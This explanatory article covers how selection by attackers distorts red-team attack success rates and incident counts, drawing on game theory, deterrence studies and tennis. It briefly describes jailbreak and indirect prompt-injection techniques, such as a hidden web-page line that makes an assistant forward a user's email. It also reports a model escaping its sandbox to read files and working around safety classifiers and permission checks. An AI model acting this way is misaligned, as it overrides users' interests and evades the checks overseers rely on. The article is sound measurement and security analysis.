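# Reading red-team and incident statistics when adversaries choose where to attack

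## What red-team and incident statistics count, and who chooses the attacks

Red-team and incident statistics both serve as evidence of how well an AI system withstands misuse. Red-team statistics come from tests in which people or programs attack the system on purpose, while incident statistics come from records of what went wrong while the system was in use. Both depend on the strength of the defense, meaning any measure that is supposed to stop an attack or misuse, such as a model's trained refusals, a filter on its inputs or a company's security control. They also depend on attackers' decisions about whether an attack is worth the trouble, which system to go after and when to stop. A stronger defense can therefore show a higher failure rate than a weaker one.

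### Basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system. A bank might pay a team to spend a week trying to make its customer-service chatbot reveal account details.

A jailbreak is an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around the restrictions on what the model will produce. For example, a user asks for help with a phishing website, gets a refusal, then asks again and tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's".

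Prompt injection exploits the way many applications combine instructions from a trusted party, such as the developer, with text from unvetted sources. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model. For example, an attacker might hide a line of text on a web page to make an AI assistant reading the page forward its user's email.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts, or tries at breaking a defense, divided by the number of attempts counted. Forty successes in 1,000 attempts give an ASR of 4%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ASR as a standard metric throughout the research literature.

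An incident is a recorded case of harm, attempted misuse or system misbehavior, under whatever definition the recorder uses. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity as low, but the case still adds one to an incident count.

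### Numerator, denominator, and the process behind them

Any of these figures has a numerator and a denominator, and behind both lies some process that decided which attacks took place.

The numerator needs a judge, human or automated, to decide which attacks succeeded. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the ASR in a way that makes this visible:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

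Here $x_i$ is an attack prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the model's response, and $E$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. To test how much $E$ matters, the researchers ran Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends stock attacks, against three models and had two judges score the same responses. One was Garak's default, mostly a set of keyword and pattern rules, and the other was a language model. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Reported scores could vary by up to ±33% with the attacks and responses held fixed. Two Garak scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge produced both, though disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

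Denominators vary just as much. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, had a prompt-injection success rate of zero across 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That rate is per scenario. In a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against the same model was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Both figures are good, and they don't conflict because they count different things. If the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of all the situations that matter, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

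Incident figures often have no denominator, as with the sandbox case, but some do. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). That rate may be negligible, but at 0.01%, ten million completions would include a thousand cases. The figure also covers only what the monitoring caught, and incident records in general miss whatever nobody notices or reports.

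Who chooses the attacks depends on the setting. A scanner like Garak runs the same list of attacks, written by its developers, against every model. A hired red team follows a brief. Once a system is open to the public, nobody assigns the attacks, and attackers choose them for their own reasons.

### What attackers decide

An attacker's choices come down to four: whether to attack, which target, by what method, and how long to persist.

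A defense can deter people by making an attack not worth attempting. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, so it leaves out the attacks that were deterred. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a chatbot and 900 lose interest when they hear about a new filter. The ASR afterwards describes only the other 100, who are unlikely to be typical of the original 1,000.

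The choice of target can affect an attack's success more than anything about the model. VentureBeat reported two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A tester can report both results, but an attacker who can reach both settings has good reason to choose the graphical interface. Data from real attacks would then contain few attempts on the coding environment. If the developer later hardens the graphical interface, some attackers will move elsewhere, which is called displacement.

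Method is how the attacker carries out the attack. Some attackers paste in a prompt they found online. Others use adaptive attacks, which they revise after watching how a particular defense behaves, for instance by encoding a request that a keyword filter has just blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results against adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browser use, so a reader can at least distinguish target from method.

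A model's failure rate depends on how many times the attacker tries. Gray Swan found that one "very strong" prompt injection got through the safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-0.047)^k$, which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rate for a hundred attempts is much lower, at 63%. Presumably some of the attack goals were nearly hopeless however often the attacker tried, while others succeeded within a few attempts. Nobody can therefore work out the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate alone.

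Per-attempt figures can also understate how often persistent attackers succeed. If an attacker fails nine times, succeeds on the tenth try and then stops, the ASR is 10% per attempt but 100% per attacker.

### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ask when a difference between two ASRs supports a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is better. They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of those patients. But the claim that the new treatment is superior also concerns patients outside the trial, and the trial's percentages are only estimates of survival rates in that wider population.

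An ASR, they argue, is an estimate in the same sense. The quantity behind it is the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model, which has three parts:

- success criteria, which define exactly what response from the system counts as a failure of the defense;
- a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each;
- conditions, which cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

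In notation slightly simplified from theirs, the quantity is $\alpha(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}; L)$ for success criteria $s$, goals $\mathcal{D}$, conditions $\mathcal{C}$ and system $L$. Changing $s$, $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{C}$ can change $\alpha$ even if the system stays the same.

Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, no medical journal would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

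The mistake of comparing a two-year figure with a three-year one is easy to find in AI research. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The method that scored 0.31 got one response per harmful request. The other sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings of the model, 392 in all, and scored a success if the most promising one was harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the methods.

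They then reran part of the study, with 49 responses from each setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest "temperatures", the settings that make a model's output most random, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries still rose with temperature. An average can hide this. Suppose the single-try rate is 20%. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 20% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 49 tries. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, practically all of them will have.

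Their last experiment is the most relevant to attacker persistence. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to a version of Llama 2 fifty times at high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about fifty tries. Most of the methods scored below 60% on this model. The two teams used different judges, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Still, repeating a request without any jailbreak technique seems to work nearly as well as the best method.

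Measurements can also be invalid for more mundane reasons. Of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in the same set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one would clearly violate the policy it was meant to test. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Judges also make mistakes, and using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In one calculation by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are still 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. The paper also cites a published case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. One attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed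 rules, but 64% and 36% when judged by ChatGPT.

The argument rests on arithmetic, so the age of the Llama 2 models doesn't affect it. Nor does it affect the paper's practical warning that researchers often can't repair such problems afterwards unless the original experiment logged its data in great detail.

### When the attackers set the distribution

In this framework, the tester states a distribution of goals as part of defining what to measure, then tries to find requests that match it. In data from a public competition or a product in use, the attackers determine that distribution. They also set many of the conditions, because they choose the method and the number of tries.

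Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a similar case in an appendix. They write that if the goals are the harmful requests that actually turn up in a system's use, it is reasonable to compare success rates for two kinds of harm as rates of bad behavior under typical use. They add that the comparison would not show the system to be more vulnerable to one kind of harm in any absolute sense. Beyond their point, the defense can itself change the distribution. It may deter some attackers, displace others and attract a few who like a challenge. In the notation above, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ then depend on $L$, so comparing two defenses in open use means comparing two different threat models.

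Developers' access rules can have the same effect. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations. A difference in misuse rates between the two could therefore come from the safeguards, the users, or both.

This problem is called selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from the cases a claim is about. If the only evidence about a lock comes from burglars who looked at it and decided to try it, a claim about how it would fare against burglars in general will be biased. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

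One remedy is to calculate the attack success rate (ASR) for a fixed attacker mix, meaning fixed shares of attempts from each type of attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices succeed in 2% of attempts against a defense and experts in 20%. In January, novices make 900 attempts and experts 100, which gives 18 + 20 = 38 successes and an ASR of 3.8%. In February, each group makes 500 attempts, which gives 10 + 100 = 110 successes and an ASR of 11%. The change in mix nearly triples the ASR, although the defense is the same.

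The standardized success rate is the success rate a defense would show if one stated attacker mix had to attack it. If $p_t(d)$ is the success rate of attacker type $t$ against defense $d$, and $w_t$ is the share of attempts by that type in the stated mix, then

$$\text{standardized rate}(d) = \sum_t w_t \, p_t(d)$$

The rate is 3.8% in both months if there are nine novice attempts for each expert one, and 11% in both if the split is even. Neither mix is the correct one, and the choice should depend on which attackers one is worried about. An ordinary ASR is also a weighted average, but its weights come from whatever mix of attempts that defense happened to face.

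One defense is strictly stronger than another if no type of attacker succeeds more often against it and at least one type succeeds less often. Under any fixed mix of attacker types, the stronger defense's standardized rate is no higher than the other's, but its ordinary ASR can be higher. Calculating the standardized rate requires $p_t(d)$ for every type in the mix, measured with the same number of allowed tries. If no experts attacked a defense, the data contain no expert success rate to use in the calculation.

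## How attacker choice can make a stronger defense look worse

Two types of attacker and attacks that take resources to mount are enough for a strictly stronger defense to have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than a weaker one.

### Deterrence removes the attackers who usually fail

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into a system, 900 with low skill and 100 with high skill. A successful attack is worth 100 to each of them, and the time, money and risk of an attempt amount to a loss of 5. Each person knows their own chance of success, $p$, and makes one attempt if the expected gain, $100p$, exceeds 5, so people attack when their chance is above 5%.

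| | Weak defense | Strong defense |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill chance of success | 10% | 1% |
| High-skill chance of success | 40% | 30% |
| Low-skill attempts | 900 | 0 |
| High-skill attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches | 90 + 40 = 130 | 30 |
| ASR | 13% | 30% |

Low-skill attackers expect to gain 10 from attacking the weak defense, which is more than the cost of 5. They expect to gain only 1 from attacking the strong defense, so they don't attack it. As a result, the strong defense has more than twice the weak defense's ASR but less than a quarter of its breaches. If all 1,000 people had attacked the strong defense, they would have made 9 + 30 = 39 breaches, an ASR of 3.9%.

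Let $s_t(d)$ be the share of attempts on defense $d$ that come from attacker type $t$, and $p_t(d)$ that type's success rate, as before. Then

$$\text{ASR}(d) = \sum_t s_t(d)\, p_t(d)$$

Because the shares depend on the defense, the difference between the strong defense $S$ and the weak defense $W$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{ASR}(S)-\text{ASR}(W) = \underbrace{\sum_t s_t(W)\,[p_t(S)-p_t(W)]}_{\text{defense effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_t [s_t(S)-s_t(W)]\,p_t(S)}_{\text{attacker-mix effect}}$$

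The defense effect is 0.9 × (1 − 10) + 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −9.1 percentage points. The attacker-mix effect is (0 − 0.9) × 1 + (1 − 0.1) × 30 = +26.1 points. The two add up to the 17-point rise. The split depends somewhat on convention. Holding the attacker mix at the strong defense's gives −10 and +27, so the signs don't change.

The stronger defense looks worse only when an attempt costs between 1 and 10. If it costs less than 1, everybody attacks both defenses, and the strong one has the lower ASR, 3.9% against 13%. If it costs between 10 and 30, only high-skill attackers attack either defense, and the strong one again has the lower ASR, 30% against 40%. Between 30 and 40, nobody attacks the strong defense, so it has no ASR. Low-skill people must also make up more than a third of the population, because otherwise the weak defense's ASR would be at least as high as the strong one's 30%.

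The number of breaches doesn't have this problem in the example. Strengthening the defense lowers everybody's chance of success and brings in no new attackers, so breaches can only fall or stay the same. A complete count would rank the two defenses correctly as long as attackers have nowhere else to attack.

The mix effect can also be negative. Suppose an attempt costs skilled attackers 35, because they have better uses for their time, but costs low-skill attackers only 0.5. Everyone still attacks the weak defense, but the skilled attackers now skip the strong one. The strong defense looks better as a result, with an ASR of 1% instead of the 3.9% it would have if everyone attacked it. To tell which way deterrence biases a defense's ASR, one has to know which attackers were deterred.

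### The same reversal in international crises

Political scientists encountered this effect in a dispute over military threats. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state promised to defend the target. They counted 34 in which the defender's threat succeeded. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes by the same definition.

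Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that the disagreement comes from how crises begin. A state that expects firm resistance usually starts a crisis only if it wants the prize badly enough to risk a war. Among the crises that do occur, the most credible threats therefore tend to face the most determined challengers, and should fail more often than less credible ones. Lebow and Stein had discarded many cases because the threats weren't credible enough. If Fearon is right, that alone would lower the success rate.

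Fearon distinguishes general deterrence, which prevents a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which operates after one. The 900 people who never attack the strong defense correspond to successes of general deterrence, and no list of crises would include them. In Fearon's argument, the remaining challengers differ from the deterred ones in motivation, whereas in the worked example they differed in skill. Fearon supports the argument with a bargaining model and several historical cases, which make the selection effect a plausible explanation of the dispute but don't settle how much of the gap it accounts for.

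### Why threat and vulnerability can't be estimated separately

Several methods for protecting US infrastructure against terrorism use the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Cox objects in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the formula does not adjust for correlations among the three. Cox also objects to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents, who adapt to what they learn.

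The deterrence example shows how large the error from correlation can be. With the strong defense in place, the average person has a 10% probability of attacking, since 100 of the 1,000 do. The average chance of success across all 1,000 is 3.9%. Multiplying the two averages by 1,000 people gives 3.9 breaches, but the true number is 30. The product is too low because the people who attack are the people who are good at it. In fact, the mix effect is exactly the covariance between attacking and being able to succeed, divided by the probability of attacking:

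$$\frac{0.030 - 0.10 \times 0.039}{0.10} = 0.261$$

An analyst can also err in the other direction by multiplying the 1,000 attempts from before the upgrade by the 30% ASR from after it. This forecasts 300 breaches, ten times too many. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives the right number only if both come from the same situation, and then the product is just the number of breaches already on record.

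Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that an attack's probability of success "given that it occurs" leaves out why it occurs. They imagine an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who strikes only when that chance reaches some threshold. Suppose two such attackers face the same target, and each day's chance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. The one who waits for at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time and strike on day 2, on average. The one who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time and strike on day 10, on average.

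Information matters as much as patience. In another of their examples, attack plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and the attacker can try only one. What the attacker can find out beforehand determines what the record will show:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Probability of attack on A | Probability of attack on B | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
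| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 72% |
| Whether A and B will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 100% |

The attack probabilities come from Brown and Cox, and the success rates follow from them. An attacker who can check both plans never launches one that will fail, so every recorded attack succeeds, even though neither target has become weaker. The probability of a successful attack is 72% when the attacker can check both plans or only B, and 60% when the attacker knows nothing. Brown and Cox describe the case where the attacker can check both plans as having the lowest risk, because it is the only one in which there might be no attack, but that's wrong if risk is measured by expected successes.

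The defender's best response changes too. In their example, a successful attack kills a million people if there is no protection. Guarding B heavily would save 900,000 of them if the attacker chooses B, while guarding both lightly would save 800,000 whichever the attacker chooses. Guarding B heavily is best against an attacker who can't do useful research. If the attacker can find out whether B will work, guarding both lightly is better, because it saves 576,000 lives on average and guarding B heavily saves 540,000.

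### Valuable targets draw attacks to better defenses

Attackers who can choose their targets weigh the prize against the chance of success. Suppose a breach of system A is worth 100 to an attacker and 20% of attempts succeed, while a breach of system B is worth 10 and 50% of attempts succeed. The expected gain per attempt is 20 at A and 5 at B, so every attacker chooses A, the better-defended system. If 1,000 attackers each try once, A has about 200 breaches and B has none. B's clean record is not evidence about the strength of its defense, because nobody attacked it.

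Now suppose A's owner improves its defense until attackers succeed only 4% of the time. The expected gain at A falls to 4, less than the 5 at B, so all 1,000 attackers move to B and make 500 breaches there. Across the two systems, breaches have risen from 200 to 500 and the ASR from 20% to 50%, even though A's defense improved and B's didn't change. If the defenders lose what the attackers gain, total losses have fallen from 20,000 to 5,000. Someone who counted incidents without considering their severity would get the direction of change wrong.

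In *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson developed a more general version of this choice. The attacker sees how well each asset is protected and attacks the one with the highest product $a_i p_i$, where $a_i$ is its value to the attacker and $p_i$ is the chance of success. The defender has to guess the attacker's values. In an extension, the attacker strikes only if the highest product exceeds an opportunity cost $K$, which can include resources, expected retaliation or the value of attacking somebody else. Protecting an asset then leads some attackers to give up and sends others elsewhere.

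An asset can therefore be too secure. Suppose an attacker values two buildings equally, but the defender would lose 1 if the first were destroyed and 100 if the second were. An attack would have a 30% chance of destroying the first and a 20% chance of destroying the second. The attacker chooses the first, and the defender's expected loss is 0.3. If the defender hardens the first building so that its chance of destruction falls to 10%, the attacker switches to the second and the expected loss rises to 20. Bier accordingly suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks may be a sign that a defense is working. That is possible, but the attacks alone can't confirm it, because a defense that fails in small ways would produce them too.

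Displacement is easy to miss when each system has its own owner, because an evaluation that looked at one owner's records would count attacks diverted to a neighbor as prevented. The owner who diverts them has fewer incidents to report and, considering only their own interests, has spent the money well. In Bier's model, separate owners who reason this way enter a security race and spend more in total than a single defender of all the assets would.

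Testing such a defense with random attacks would also be misleading. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) compares attackers who pick targets at random with attackers who look for the most damage. Suppose there are ten equally valuable assets, an attacker can destroy one, and the defender can make one invulnerable. A random attacker wastes a tenth of all attacks on the protected asset. An attacker who can see the protection picks another asset, so the protection doesn't reduce the damage.

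### Inspection can equalize success rates

An attacker's choice of target can also make defenses of very different strength look identical. Suppose an inspector has to cover two targets, A and B, which are equally valuable to an attacker, but can be at only one at a time. When the inspector is present, the check at A catches 90% of attacks and the check at B catches 50%. Neither the inspector nor the attacker knows where the other will go.

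Let $q$ be the probability that the inspector goes to A. An attack on A then has a $0.9q$ chance of ending in a catch, and an attack on B a $0.5(1-q)$ chance. If these differ, the attacker will go wherever the chance is lower, and the inspector should spend more time there. The inspector does best by making them equal:

$$0.9q = 0.5(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{5}{14} \approx 36\%$$

The catch rate is then 0.9 × 5/14 = 9/28, or about 32%, at both targets. The same reasoning gives the attacker's strategy. If $a$ is the probability of an attack on A, the inspector is indifferent between the targets when $0.9a = 0.5(1-a)$, so $a$ is also 5/14, and about 36% of attacks go to A and 64% to B. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Economists have used tennis serves to test the prediction of equal success rates.

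In a run of 1,960 attacks, the averages would look like this:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 700 | 1,260 |
| Attacks during an inspection | 250 | 810 |
| Attacks caught | 225 | 405 |
| Caught, as a share of all attacks | 32% | 32% |
| Caught, as a share of inspected attacks | 90% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the numbers of attacks and catches would conclude that the two checks are equally good. The bottom row shows the difference, but it can be calculated only if the records show which attacks were inspected. The comparison works because the attacker can't tell when an inspection is on, so the inspected attacks are a random sample of the attacks on that target.

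Equilibrium can also hide an improvement. If the catch rates when inspected are $x$ at A and $y$ at B, the equilibrium catch rate at both targets is $xy/(x+y)$. Raising B's catch rate when inspected from 50% to 60% raises the equilibrium rate at both targets from 32% to 36%. A benefits because the inspector can now spend more time there. An evaluator who used A as an unchanged comparison group would therefore find no effect from the upgrade.

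Attackers equalize expected gain, so the success rates at A and B are equal only because the prizes are equal. If A were worth a fifth more than B, the equilibrium catch rates would be about 40% at A and 28% at B, even though neither check had changed.

### Stackelberg security games

In the deterrence and target-value examples, the attacker responds to a defense already in place. In the inspection example, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists treat these as different games. The first kind, in which a leader commits and a follower responds, is called a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described firms that set their output in turn.

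In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a strategy, often a randomized one, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. After weeks of watching, the attacker might know that guards are at a gate on half the days, but not whether they will be there tomorrow. In simultaneous play, the attacker can't observe the strategy and has to predict what the defender will do. The usual solution for simultaneous play is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

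Moving first can be an advantage. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give an example in which one player picks row a or b and the other picks column c or d. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a is better than b for the row player whatever the other player does. When both players move at once, the row player therefore picks a, the column player picks c, and each gets 1. If the row player can instead commit to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the column player expects 0.5 from either column. By the usual convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the column player picks d and the row player gets 2.5 on average.

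The order of play makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspection example is zero-sum, so its 32% catch rate holds even if the attacker knows the inspector's probabilities. But the 36–64 split of attacks may not hold, because an attacker who knows he faces the same odds at both targets has no reason to prefer any particular split.

Real security problems are rarely zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the defender's best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The main condition is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. A defender in such a game doesn't need to know whether attackers are watching. This is useful because it is often doubtful that they are, since surveillance is costly and undercover officers are hard to observe. The result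 can fail if an attacker can strike several targets at once.

The best defense in these games evens out the attacker's expected payoffs. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards:

| Target | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Probability of a guard | Chance of finding no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
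| 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | −5 | 10 | 67% | 33% |

The attacker's expected payoff is zero at every target. At target 4, for example, the attacker has a two-thirds chance of losing 5 and a one-third chance of gaining 10. The chance of finding no guard still ranges from 33% to 67% across the targets. Under the tie-breaking convention, the attacker chooses target 1, where the defender loses least, so the record would contain no attacks on the other three.

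Sinha and colleagues list practical uses of these models: randomized checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport from 2007, schedules for US air marshals from 2009, and patrols for the Coast Guard and for wildlife rangers. Defenders use the models to choose a defense, which is a different task from judging one by its record.

Robert Powell, a political scientist, worked out how to divide a limited budget against a strategic attacker. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with sites that have to be protected one by one, then adds measures such as border defense that protect every site, threats that are partly natural, and uncertainty about which targets the terrorists prefer. Attackers may also learn from how the budget is spent. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007), the defender knows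 which sites are weak and the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but may also reveal the weakness and attract an attack. If weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, secrecy generally matters more, and the defender divides the budget the same way however vulnerable each site is.

More recent work by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, studies a defender who faces attackers whose numbers, types and capacity to strike multiple targets vary over time. Even when the defender sees only the total outcome of each round, their method learns to do nearly as well as the best single strategy in hindsight. The total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds the guaranteed average shortfall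 is a tenth as large. The method assumes that the defender knows what each type of attacker wants, but the defender can learn which strategy works best from data that don't reveal which attackers were present.

### When the reversal cannot occur

If all attackers are identical and make the same kind of attempt, a stronger defense can't change the mix of attempts. The ASR at a given target is then the probability that an attempt succeeds, which a stronger defense can't increase. This holds only for the ASR at that target. Incident counts can still be misleading, as they were when identical attackers chose between systems A and B.

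The reversal also can't occur if attackers have no choice. When a tester assigns the same mix of attackers to both defenses and makes them all attack, the mix effect is zero and only the defense effect remains. Comparing standardized rates also removes the mix effect. Even when attackers can choose, a change of mix can't produce a reversal if the best attackers succeed less often against the strong defense than the average attacker does against the weak one. The deterrence example doesn't meet this condition, because experts succeed 30% of the time against the strong defense, while the average attacker succeeds 13% of the time against the weak one.

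Keeping the mix of people fixed doesn't solve the problem if they can choose how hard to try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, a game-theoretic analysis, finds that more defense can lead attackers to try either harder or less hard. Suppose the chance of success is $e/(e+d)$ for effort $e$ and defense $d$, and success is worth 100 units of effort to the attacker. The most profitable effort is then $\sqrt{100d}-d$. Raising the defense from 4 to 25 increases effort from 16 to 25, and raising it again to 49 reduces effort to 21. The success rate falls throughout, from 80% to 50% to 30%. But a test that kept effort at 16 would show a success rate of 39% against a defense of 25, instead of the 50% that attackers would achieve.

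### Misinformed and imperfectly rational attackers

Real attackers don't know their exact chances of success. In the deterrence example, suppose low-skill attackers mistake the strong defense for the weak one. All 900 of them attack, and the ASR drops from 30% to 3.9%, while breaches rise from 30 to 39. Now suppose low-skill attackers mistake the weak defense for the strong one and avoid it. Its ASR rises from 13% to 40%, while breaches fall from 130 to 40. In both cases the ASR and the number of breaches move in opposite directions.

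The reversal is also less robust than it appears from the original numbers. It disappears if 142 or more of the 900 low-skill attackers try the strong defense anyway, because their failures bring its ASR below 13%. The stronger defense therefore looks worse only if it deters at least about five in six of them. It may not deter that many where attacking takes almost no money or effort, or where people enjoy trying.

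Models of imperfectly rational attackers replace the single best target with a set of probabilities. In one form that Sinha and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing a target rises with its attractiveness and falls with the chance of meeting a guard. The choice between systems A and B can be treated similarly, with the probability of choosing A equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(20-5)}}$$

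where 20 and 5 are the expected gains and $\lambda$ measures how reliably attackers pick the better option. At $\lambda = 0.1$, about 82% choose A. Of 1,000 attackers, roughly 818 then make 164 breaches at A and 182 make 91 at B. The better-defended system still has more incidents, but B now has a record too, and its 50% success rate is there for anyone to see. Mistakes by attackers can thus supply data that perfectly rational attackers would not. If attackers chose at random, A would have 100 breaches and B 250, and the counts would rank the defenses correctly.

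Attackers also learn from whether their past attacks succeeded. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models this behavior, and *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) studies it in opportunistic crime. If attackers return to what worked last time, the mix of them at a target can change from month to month while the target's defense stays the same.

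Bier's model deliberately excludes hackers who like to attack the most secure systems for the challenge. If it included them, the one reassuring result of the deterrence example, that breaches can't rise when the defense improves, would no longer hold. If the strong defense attracted 400 more experts who would have ignored the weak one, they would add 120 breaches to the original 30. The total of 150 would exceed the weak defense's 130, even though every type of attacker is less likely to succeed against the strong defense.

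## Evidence from tennis, police searches and terrorism

Game models of attack and defense assume that each side notices what the other does and responds in its own interest. Tennis provides the clearest test of this assumption, because observers can see where each serve goes and who wins the point. Police searches and terrorism are harder to study but more like the misuse of AI systems, because would-be offenders hide what they are doing and can decide not to do it at all.

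### Tennis serves

A server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to guess which before the ball arrives. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, give an illustrative game in which the server wins the point with these probabilities:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

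The receiver defends the right better. After a correct guess, the server wins 49% of points when serving right and 58% when serving left. But if the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points in either direction. If the receiver guessed left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right, and should serve left every time. Equal success rates therefore depend on how well the defender divides attention, as they did for the inspector with two targets.

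Nobody can observe the receiver's guess, so Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested only whether servers won equally often in both directions. They watched videotapes of ten matches between top male players and recorded the direction of every first serve. Each match gave them four tests, one for each server on each side of the court, for a total of 40. Even if every receiver played perfectly, about two of the 40 tests should fail by chance at the 5% significance level. Only one failed, for Pete Sampras at the 1995 US Open. From one side of the court, he won 61% of points when serving left and 85% when serving right.

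That is weaker support than it sounds, because each test used fewer than 100 serves. Over 79 serves at the 1980 US Open, John McEnroe won 59% of points when he served in one direction and 75% when he served in the other, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

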